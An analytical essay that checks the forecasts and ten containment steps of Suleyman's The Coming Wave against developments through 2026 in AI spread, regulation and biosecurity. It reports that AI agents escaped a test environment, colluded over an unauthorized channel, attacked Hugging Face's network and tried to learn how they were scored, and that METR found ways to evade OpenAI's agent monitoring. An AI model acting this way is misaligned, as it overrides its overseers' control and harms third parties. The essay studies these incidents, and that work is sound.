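# Predictions in Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave (2023) and how they stand

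## The book and its claim that AI and synthetic biology can hardly be contained

*The Coming Wave* is a 2023 book about artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology by Mustafa Suleyman, a British technology entrepreneur, with Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher. It is written in the first person from Suleyman's point of view. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. After about a decade there, he became a vice president at Google, DeepMind's parent company. He then co-founded Inflection AI, which he was running when the book came out, and since 2024 he has led Microsoft AI.

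In September 2023, The Bodley Head published the book in Britain and Crown published it in the United States. The 2025 paperbacks have a new afterword and a new subtitle, "AI, Power and Our Future".

Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment in the glossary of *The Coming Wave* as the "ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". They define synthetic biology as the ability to design new organisms or redesign existing biological systems. *From the Page* (Suleyman, 2025), an excerpt from chapter 3, adds that containment applies at any stage of development or deployment and sometimes means keeping a technology from spreading at all. By this definition, a law that makes AI somewhat safer does not contain it unless somebody could also shut it down if necessary.

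### How the argument runs

Suleyman and Bhaskar start from history, arguing that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads. The book lists 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, from fire to the internet, and treats the present wave as the 25th. Attempts to stop the spread mostly failed, including the Ottoman Empire's effort to keep out printing in Arabic.

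As a technology spreads, its makers lose control over how people use it. Edison intended the phonograph to record people's thoughts, but buyers wanted music. Refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer. Suleyman calls the worst of these unintended consequences "revenge effects". He calls the combination of wide spread and unforeseeable effects the containment problem.

So far this applies to plows and telephones. AI and synthetic biology are supposed to be harder cases because they share four features:

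- Asymmetry: a small group, or one person, can do damage out of all proportion to their numbers.
- Hyper-evolution: the technology improves in fast cycles while its cost falls.
- Omni-use: it is general, so the same system serves medicine, commerce and attack.
- Autonomy: it increasingly acts without a person directing each step.

Each feature weakens a familiar tool of control. Governments that watch only other governments will miss people acting alone, and rules written for this year's systems are outdated by next year. A ban on a general technology prevents its benefits as well as its harms. The more a system acts by itself, the less its maker or user can foresee what it will do.

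Suleyman and Bhaskar also name geopolitical competition, huge financial rewards and a culture of open research as motives for developing these technologies. Because many states and companies feel these pressures at once, restraint by any one of them changes little. The nation-state would have to impose restraint, but Suleyman and Bhaskar think it is getting weaker just when people need it. They expect misinformation, lost jobs, new forms of violence and catastrophic accidents to strain governments that are already struggling.

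The book calls the result the dilemma. If the technologies are left open, somebody eventually causes a catastrophe, but controls strict enough to prevent that lead to a surveillance state. Giving the technologies up altogether is not a solution either, since stagnant societies, in Suleyman's reading of history, tend to collapse. The book describes a "narrow path" between these outcomes that gets narrower as the technology gets cheaper.

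### "Not possible" and "must be possible"

Chapter 1 is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and chapter 13 "Containment Must Be Possible". The first title describes where current trends lead, though Suleyman hedges it with "on the face of it", and the second expresses a need, so they do not quite contradict each other. If both catastrophe and dystopia are unacceptable, people have to find a third outcome, but needing one is not evidence that it exists. A *Book review* on the site GreaterWrong picks out the sentence that best captures this mixture, in which Suleyman concedes "compelling evidence" against containment but adds that "temperamentally I remain an optimist".

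In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs estimate that three-quarters of the book argues that containment is "not possible". They wonder whether the remaining quarter shows what Suleyman condemns in others as pessimism aversion, the tendency to look away from conclusions that are too dark.

Suleyman says he would like nothing better than to be proven wrong, but it is hard to see what could refute a thesis stated this way. If regulators bring one system under control, he can reply that the wave as a whole continues, and if they fail, he was right. Pessimism aversion makes the thesis even harder to refute, because it gives him a psychological explanation for disagreement in advance. He does list the obvious objections (that change is incremental, that institutions cope, that doomsayers have usually been wrong), but he replies largely by diagnosing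 the people who make them.

The premises are easier to test than the conclusion. They imply three predictions, any of which could turn out false. Powerful models should spread soon after they are invented, companies should be unwilling to hold back on their own, and individuals should be gaining the means to engineer dangerous organisms.

### AI: how fast it spreads

The clearest measure of spread is the gap between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once thousands of people have copied an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it the way a company can withdraw a closed one.

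*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on December 3, 2026. It took the best open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched it. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

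Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found a gap of 6 to 7 months, which Barry reported in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a slightly older pair of open models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

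| Measure | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best US open model, same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

These figures strongly support the book's premise. Within months, downloadable models can do whatever closed models can, often for less money. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges half what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5.

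Profit pushes companies to give away model weights as well as to build models, though the book's list of motives does not make this obvious. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how demand for an earlier Kimi model overwhelmed Moonshot's computers within three days. Releasing the weights lets other firms run the model on their own computers, so it can reach more users than Moonshot could serve alone. Governments have not blocked such releases. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

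Raschka counts only publicly released models, and the labs may have reached the same scores privately some time earlier, so the true lag is probably longer. The gap also doesn't seem to be closing steadily. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, was 71 days behind at release, the later DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, later still, was 64 days behind. A delay of a few months has been normal for over two years, which is of some use to people who need to patch software before attackers get equivalent tools.

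It does not amount to containment, though. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer keep offensive hacking abilities in friendly hands. Safeguards spread less well than capabilities do. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI tested the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them.

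In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is the kind of event Suleyman had in mind when he wrote about autonomy. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats it as the point at which AI completed a whole cyberattack by itself.

### AI: whether anyone holds back

One premise of the book concerns motives. In chapter 1, Suleyman and Bhaskar find it "difficult to see" how states or corporations could be persuaded to "unilaterally give up" such powers. In the fall of 2026, however, a leading company did hold back, at least a little.

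In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Dario Amodei argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he admitted that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom". Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, responded favorably. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its makers intend. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no incident prompted the decision, and Amodei will extend the delay if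 the safety work falls short.

This counts against the book's claim, because Anthropic was in a close commercial race and gave up time that its rivals could use, though no law required it to. Investors did not obviously mind, since the company's shares rose almost 16 percent that day, but one day's trading less than two weeks after a stock market debut is weak evidence.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) modeled the six-week delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues during that time. The group suspects this figure is slightly too low. In the essay Lifland responds to, Anthropic also promises to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. This may matter more,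 since Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, on the forum LessWrong, one reader questioned whether even the six weeks were a sacrifice, asking if Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that faking such a public commitment would invite a whistleblower, but neither offered evidence.

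Amodei largely agrees with Suleyman that AI can hardly be contained. He calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland, by contrast, wants a pause as soon as possible, to allow time for an agreement with China. But he also reasons from international rivalry, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. On this view, one company's restraint is useful as practice and as a signal, but only an international agreement could make a long enough slowdown possible.

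Karpf (2026) objects more sharply in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denying that anything about AI's future is inevitable. He argues that companies race because current rules reward racing, and that different rules would reward something else. If he is right, Suleyman has mistaken a policy choice for a law of nature. Suleyman does recognize that the rules matter, since a quarter of the book consists of proposals for changing them. But his first chapter refers to an "inherent nature of technology", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that legislation sets the pace. I think the autumn's events leave the book's prediction mostly intact, because Anthropic postponed a step but gave up nothing.

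### Synthetic biology: the seminar and the evidence

In the opening chapter, Suleyman makes his case on biology mainly through a story. Shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, he attended a seminar on technology risks at a well-known university, which he does not name. A professor with more than two decades of experience showed how quickly the price of DNA synthesizers, machines that print DNA to order, was falling. They cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a bench in a garage. The professor argued that somebody with graduate-level training, or enough patience to learn online, could soon make a pathogen worse than anything in nature. He said that one person today likely "has the capacity to kill a billion people" and needs only a motive.

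The audience was uncomfortable and objected that such diseases were surely difficult to create, and that someone could lock down the databases and secure the hardware. Suleyman presents this reaction as an example of pessimism aversion, and perhaps some of it was. But the obstacles they raised are real, and research since 2025 bears on several of them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, 2026) bears on the claim that making a dangerous virus is hard. It reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use AI models and the internet, half the internet alone, and all of them attempted a series of tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, against nearly 7 percent of the others, a difference well within chance. The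 AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So in the summer of 2025, motivation and a chatbot were plainly not enough for most beginners. The trial does not show how a trained biologist would do, which was half of the professor's claim. The models it used are also more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

Biological design is advancing faster than laboratory skill. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King and colleagues used an AI model to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses pose no threat to people, and the model's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. Nobody had shown before 2025 that AI could compose a whole working genome, and the result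 fits the book's expectation that progress in AI would speed up biology.

Making an organism from a design involves buying DNA, and something like containment exists at this step. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested the screening software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used AI to redesign harmful proteins, on the computer only, and found that the software missed many of the altered versions. The software's makers then issued a patch, after which the tools caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Defenders in the wider contest can likewise keep up as long as somebody finds the weaknesses before attackers do and reports them.

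The policy behind the screening is weaker than the software. Under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The framework also applies only to federally funded buyers, so it would not cover the private garage in the professor's story.

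In an Air University review, also titled *The Coming Wave*, US Air Force Captain Brad Worley complains that the book lacks detailed discussion of synthetic biology and that the subject is distracting when it reappears. The complaint is partly justified, because the book treats AI and biology as a single wave, but the evidence for the two differs. A model's weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing, while making a virus takes materials, equipment and practical skill, each of which gives somebody a chance to notice. The premise that technology gets cheap and spreads holds almost exactly for AI, but in biology it holds more for information and design than for the ability to make things.

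Worley also finds the book alarmist. He writes that Suleyman dwells on worst cases and neglects the possibility that societies will adapt gradually. The GreaterWrong *Book review*, by contrast, found the tone calmer than the most frightening quotations would suggest and the account of failure vague. Both reviewers have a point about the billion deaths. Suleyman repeats an unnamed speaker's estimate, with no calculation behind it. The estimate concerns what a person could do, not how likely anyone is to do it. Elsewhere in the chapter, Suleyman grants that the likelihood of each disaster "may be small".

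### Past cases of restraint

According to Mitcham and Fuchs, professional historians of technology would call the wave metaphor simplistic. It leaves out the decisions people make about technology, so a reader who accepts it has already partly accepted that control is hopeless. The history of technology also includes regulators, treaties, failed products and abandoned projects, which are left out of a count of the technologies that spread everywhere.

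Suleyman uses the damage refrigerators did to the ozone layer as an example of unintended harm. The response to that damage is also one of the best examples of containment on record. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, and largely did. This was easier because a small number of firms made the chemicals and substitutes were on the way.

Nuclear weapons are the harder case for the book, and chapter 3 considers them as a possible exception because only nine states have them eight decades after Hiroshima. Suleyman answers that the exception is partial and had special causes. Bombs are enormously expensive and difficult to build, their horror made people take the danger seriously, and decades of patient diplomacy went into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even so, there have been accidents and near misses that ended well by luck.

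The answer is persuasive for open-weight AI, because no scarce material is left to guard once the weights are released. It is less persuasive for training the largest models, which takes chips and data centers that few can afford. This is why Amodei and others put so much emphasis on export controls. Synthetic DNA falls somewhere between open-weight models and nuclear weapons in how easily it can be controlled. Suleyman himself treats the nuclear case as relevant, and in his proposals he asks for "our generation’s equivalent of the nuclear treaty".

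## The ten steps toward containment, and how far each has been taken

The final chapter of *The Coming Wave* sets out ten steps toward containment. These are recommendations rather than forecasts, so this section judges each one by how far governments, companies and the public have adopted it, and whether it worked where it was adopted.

Suleyman and Bhaskar picture the steps as concentric circles. The code and the few people who write it are at the center. The steps then move outward to auditors, hardware, developers and their companies, governments, treaties and finally the general public. The tenth step is to make the other nine work together.

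Brad Worley's Air University review calls the book alarmist and complains that Suleyman admits his own containment options are unrealistic. At least one of them has turned out to be more realistic than it seemed when the book came out. In June 2026 the US government made a company take its two most advanced models off the market.

### 1. Technical safety

The Coming Wave proposes an "Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety" and an off switch that cannot fail. It also proposes a law requiring leading AI companies to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety, and suggests at least 20 percent.

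No country has passed such a law. The nearest thing to a fixed share was OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

Public spending on AI safety is far below Apollo's scale. The moon program cost roughly $25 billion at the time, or more than $250 billion in today's money. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded government bodies in the field, has about £66 million a year, and its alignment research fund had about £27 million to give out in early 2026. Microsoft, Suleyman's employer, plans about $170 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). AI companies also fund their own safety research but don't publish comparable totals, so total spending on safety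 is uncertain.

More money might not be enough. In Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. They class AI safety with poverty as a "wicked problem", one where people disagree even about what would count as solving it.

The GreaterWrong *Book review* raises a concern about putting one organization in charge. A central program might suit interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because researchers there roughly agree on what they want. Researchers don't agree on how to give an AI its goals, and one big project could discourage new approaches that might be safer. The objection is to central direction more than to spending, and the British fund largely avoids it by giving grants to many separate teams.

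An off switch could work only for closed models, since nobody can recall an open-weight one. It also depends on someone noticing that a model needs to be switched off. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found several ways for an agent inside OpenAI to avoid the company's monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

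### 2. Audits

Suleyman argues that safety measures will struggle "if you can't verify that they are working as intended". He wants outsiders to have access to AI systems, and red teams to attack them to find their weaknesses first.

The best example so far is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

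This is close to what the book asked for, since an outside body saw private evidence and published an unflattering opinion. It is less reassuring as a safety measure, because METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. And if the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the finding will stop being true as they improve.

The arrangement was also voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but not to admit auditors.

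### 3. Choke points

Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines TSMC needs. Suleyman proposes using such bottlenecks to slow development, so that regulators and defensive technologies have time to catch up. Money may be becoming another bottleneck. *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI has reached a "watershed moment"* (Young, 2026) reports Suleyman's estimate that only five or six labs can afford the training runs of the next couple of years, at tens of billions of dollars each.

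The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, though not consistently. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the rules then allowed, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Chinese labs could also rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad without importing any. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this by requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). As of early December, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defense bill.

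*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses foreign computing power entirely. The company is predicting the effects of a rule that is less than three weeks old.

After four years of controls, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed models. The controls may have failed, or they may have kept Chinese labs from drawing level. Because the overseas loophole was open the whole time, nobody has yet seen what tight controls would do.

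The US government's purpose also differs from Suleyman's. It wants to keep American companies ahead, and those companies can use the time to build stronger models. This kind of delay slows the closest competitor but leaves regulators with about as much to catch up on as before.

### 4. Makers

Suleyman argues that "credible critics must become practitioners". He thinks people who write oversight frameworks and opinion pieces overestimate their influence, and that those who build the technology can put controls into it from the start.

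Suleyman has followed his own advice. In November 2025 he launched a superintelligence team at Microsoft, after a new agreement with OpenAI allowed the company to pursue such systems on its own. He told Fortune (2025) that David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, was "totally right" to want acceleration, and that developers should go "as fast as possible within the constraints of making sure it doesn't harm us".

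A month later, Suleyman pledged that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). The pledge is welcome, but it is hard to hold him to it because he did not say what evidence would trigger it, and Microsoft would be judging its own system.

The *Book review* objects that Suleyman tells critics to work on AI's capabilities without explaining the controversial assumptions behind that advice. Events since then support each side a little. Only somebody running an AI company could have delayed a training run, as Amodei did. But METR, which builds no frontier models, still got OpenAI's monitoring gaps made public. Suleyman's own move has so far added another well-funded competitor to the race he described.

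### 5. Businesses

The fifth step is to write a social purpose into a company's legal form. Suleyman tried this at DeepMind, where he and his co-founders spent years negotiating for a more independent structure within Google, but Google kept control.

Both leading American labs now have hybrid corporate structures. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board.

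OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit that once controlled all of OpenAI kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the board. Microsoft holds about 27 percent of the shares.

These forms allow restraint but don't require it. Anthropic delayed its next training run soon after it began selling shares to the public, so its structure at least did not prevent the decision. But the duty to the public is legally weak because generally only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so a future board that wanted to hurry would face few legal obstacles.

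### 6. Governments

Suleyman wants governments to regulate AI and to build technology themselves, so that officials understand what they are regulating. His most specific request is that governments license powerful AI systems. When the book came out, Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) described him as "on a mission" to persuade Silicon Valley and Washington of this.

The US government now has something similar without having passed a law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026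 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

By the book's definition, this is the closest anyone has come to containing a leading AI model, since a government shut one down and decided when it could return. But it is a poor template for licensing, because a company applying for a license normally knows what standard it has to meet. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

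Congress could replace this with written rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none is law.

| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
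| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for harm to third parties from unintended actions and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Schiff's bill comes closest to what Suleyman asked for. The SAFE AI Act goes further in some respects and has one Republican backer, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Anthropic has circulated its own, weaker draft. Under it, the government could block a model only by proving in court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk. After safety advocates criticized the draft, the company promised to rewrite a part that would override some state laws.

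The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Makers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and makers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies. The act does not require a license for these models. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months.

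The book's proposed tax on automation has made no progress in Washington. It was meant to pay for welfare and retraining as income shifts from workers to the owners of machines. The US tax law of July 2025 does nearly the opposite by letting companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers and robots, in the year they buy it.

Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood, who reviewed Suleyman and Bhaskar for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* in January 2025, think the book relies too heavily on the nation-state. Falling costs put these technologies within almost anyone's reach, so no single state can expect to contain them, and cooperation would require states to give up some sovereignty. The June withdrawal supports their criticism, since Washington could order an American company to pull its models but has no such power over a Chinese one. But the criticism is a little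 unfair, because the book's next step is international.

### 7. Alliances

Suleyman proposes an equivalent of the nuclear treaty and an AI Audit Authority, an international body that would monitor the most capable models against objective criteria, but neither exists.

Governments have instead held a series of summits that end in nonbinding declarations. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but that one is also unenforceable.

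The United Nations has made somewhat more progress. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments. The panel resembles one that Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, proposed in the Financial Times in October 2023, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The UN panel can assess evidence but cannot inspect companies. The United States voted against appointing its members.

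In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Mitcham and Fuchs doubted that any existing country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development worldwide, and nothing since 2024 gives much reason to disagree.

### 8. Culture

This step is modeled on aviation, where airlines and investigators share what they learn from each crash so that others can avoid the same failure. The *Book review* points out that applying this to AI assumes failures will get worse gradually enough for people to learn from the early ones.

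The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a failure of this useful kind, serious but not catastrophic, and the public learned a good deal about it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

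On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI says the three broke its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with it.

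Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but the damage to openness doesn't depend entirely on that. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. In aviation, openness doesn't rely on goodwill, because investigators have legal powers and pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties. California's SB 53 makes a start by requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and protecting some whistleblowers. It protects reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not reports to a private evaluator like METR.

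### 9. Movements

Suleyman notices that writers on technology, himself included, keep appealing to a "we" that does not exist, and he proposes, "let's build one". He does not expect engineers or governments to act without public pressure.

The public is worried. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. That month, protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it can be safe. More than 100,000 people signed it, but the companies continued developing AI.

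Campaigners have had more success with narrower aims. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after objections from state officials and child-safety groups, among others. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition to data centers, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025. Most of these opponents were concerned about electricity, water and noise, so they may be slowing AI without being part of a movement to contain it.

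Suleyman does not seem to think the "we" exists yet. In September 2026, Young reports, he said "six to eight or ten" people were steering AI and asked the rest of society to "provide counterweights".

### 10. Coherence

The last step is to keep the other nine from becoming a "gap-filled cacophony of competing programs". Some of them support each other. METR's audits gave OpenAI a reason to improve its monitoring, and a licensing agency would need to base its decisions on similar audits.

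Elsewhere the steps interfere with each other. Chip controls are meant to hold back China, whose cooperation a treaty would need. Ordering a closed American model off the market delays access by only a few months if anyone can soon download an equivalent. Auditors need employees to talk to them, and the OpenAI dismissals may make employees more cautious. DNA-order screening, the nearest thing to a choke point in biology, is unconnected to most of this work.

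No institution is responsible for all ten steps. One US department used export law to impose the most forceful measures, on chips and on the two Anthropic models, though Congress did not write that law for containment.

### What Suleyman says now

Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, wrote that nobody yet had a plan for regulating AI. He still thinks containment is necessary, but while the book is about society's control over a technology, including how widely it spreads, his recent essays are mostly about developers' control over a very capable system. Buteau, in *Lessons from Mustafa Suleyman*, quotes one in which Suleyman writes that people will have to contain and align a self-improving superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity", and that nobody has given him a reassuring answer about how to guarantee its safety. In another essay, he writes that he would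 "happily trade some autonomy for control".

In September 2026 Suleyman told the BBC that companies building systems with their own objectives, money and assets were "essentially seeding a new silicon species" that would compete with people for resources. Hunt (2026), in *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species*, reports that he wants AI to remain "subordinate" to humanity, with independent scrutiny and stronger tools for monitoring and control. Hunt notes that he did not specify the controls or say whether they should be mandatory. This request is vaguer than his 2023 call for licenses, and it comes when Congress has bills to consider. Microsoft has published a Humanist AI Code of Conduct with similar aims, according to The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026), but the code binds only Microsoft.

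Suleyman's sharpest criticism was of Anthropic, which trains Claude on a document that discusses the model's possible moral status and encourages it to act as a conscientious objector. In the interview that Young covers, he called this "very dangerous". He worries that a model trained to think of itself this way will be harder to control. But under the same document, Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it disagrees, so his company and Anthropic are closer on shutdown than his criticism implies. They differ more over whether a model should ever refuse its maker on ethical grounds.

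In November he spoke with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), published by Microsoft. They discussed whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to understand. The second possibility is close to the book's containment problem.

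## Artificial capable intelligence and the test of turning $100,000 into $1 million

The book also forecasts what AI will be able to do, in some cases with dates. The best-known forecast concerns what Suleyman calls artificial capable intelligence (ACI). In their glossary, Suleyman and Bhaskar place ACI between today's AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. ACI can handle many kinds of complex work but is "still a long way from being fully general". *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman* quotes a passage from the book saying that ACI needs only "minimal oversight".

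### The Modern Turing Test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and guess which is which. Suleyman thought in 2023 that AI had nearly passed it, and *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that two models have now done so. But Suleyman said it was "totally unclear" whether passing was a meaningful milestone (Fortune, 2023), because a system's ability to imitate conversation doesn't show whether it can plan or act.

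He therefore proposed a Modern Turing Test, in which somebody gives an AI $100,000 and the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". The book's version names Amazon as the platform. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, writes that the AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics companies, negotiate contracts, and create and run marketing campaigns. A human could still approve "various points", open the bank account and sign the contracts.

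Suleyman doesn't say how many human approvals the test allows, or whether the human may veto a bad idea. A veto could matter more than everything else the human does, so two judges could watch the same trial and disagree about whether the AI had passed.

Suleyman also wrote that people should discuss such a system, and probably pause, before anyone released it. Several companies have since given AI agents real money without pausing first.

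### When it was supposed to happen

In the July 2023 article, Suleyman suggested that a pass "could be as little as two years away". In the book, published two months later, he expected a first success sooner. The passage quoted in the *Book review* has an AI succeeding within a year "with a few minor human interventions", and probably without any human help in three to five years.

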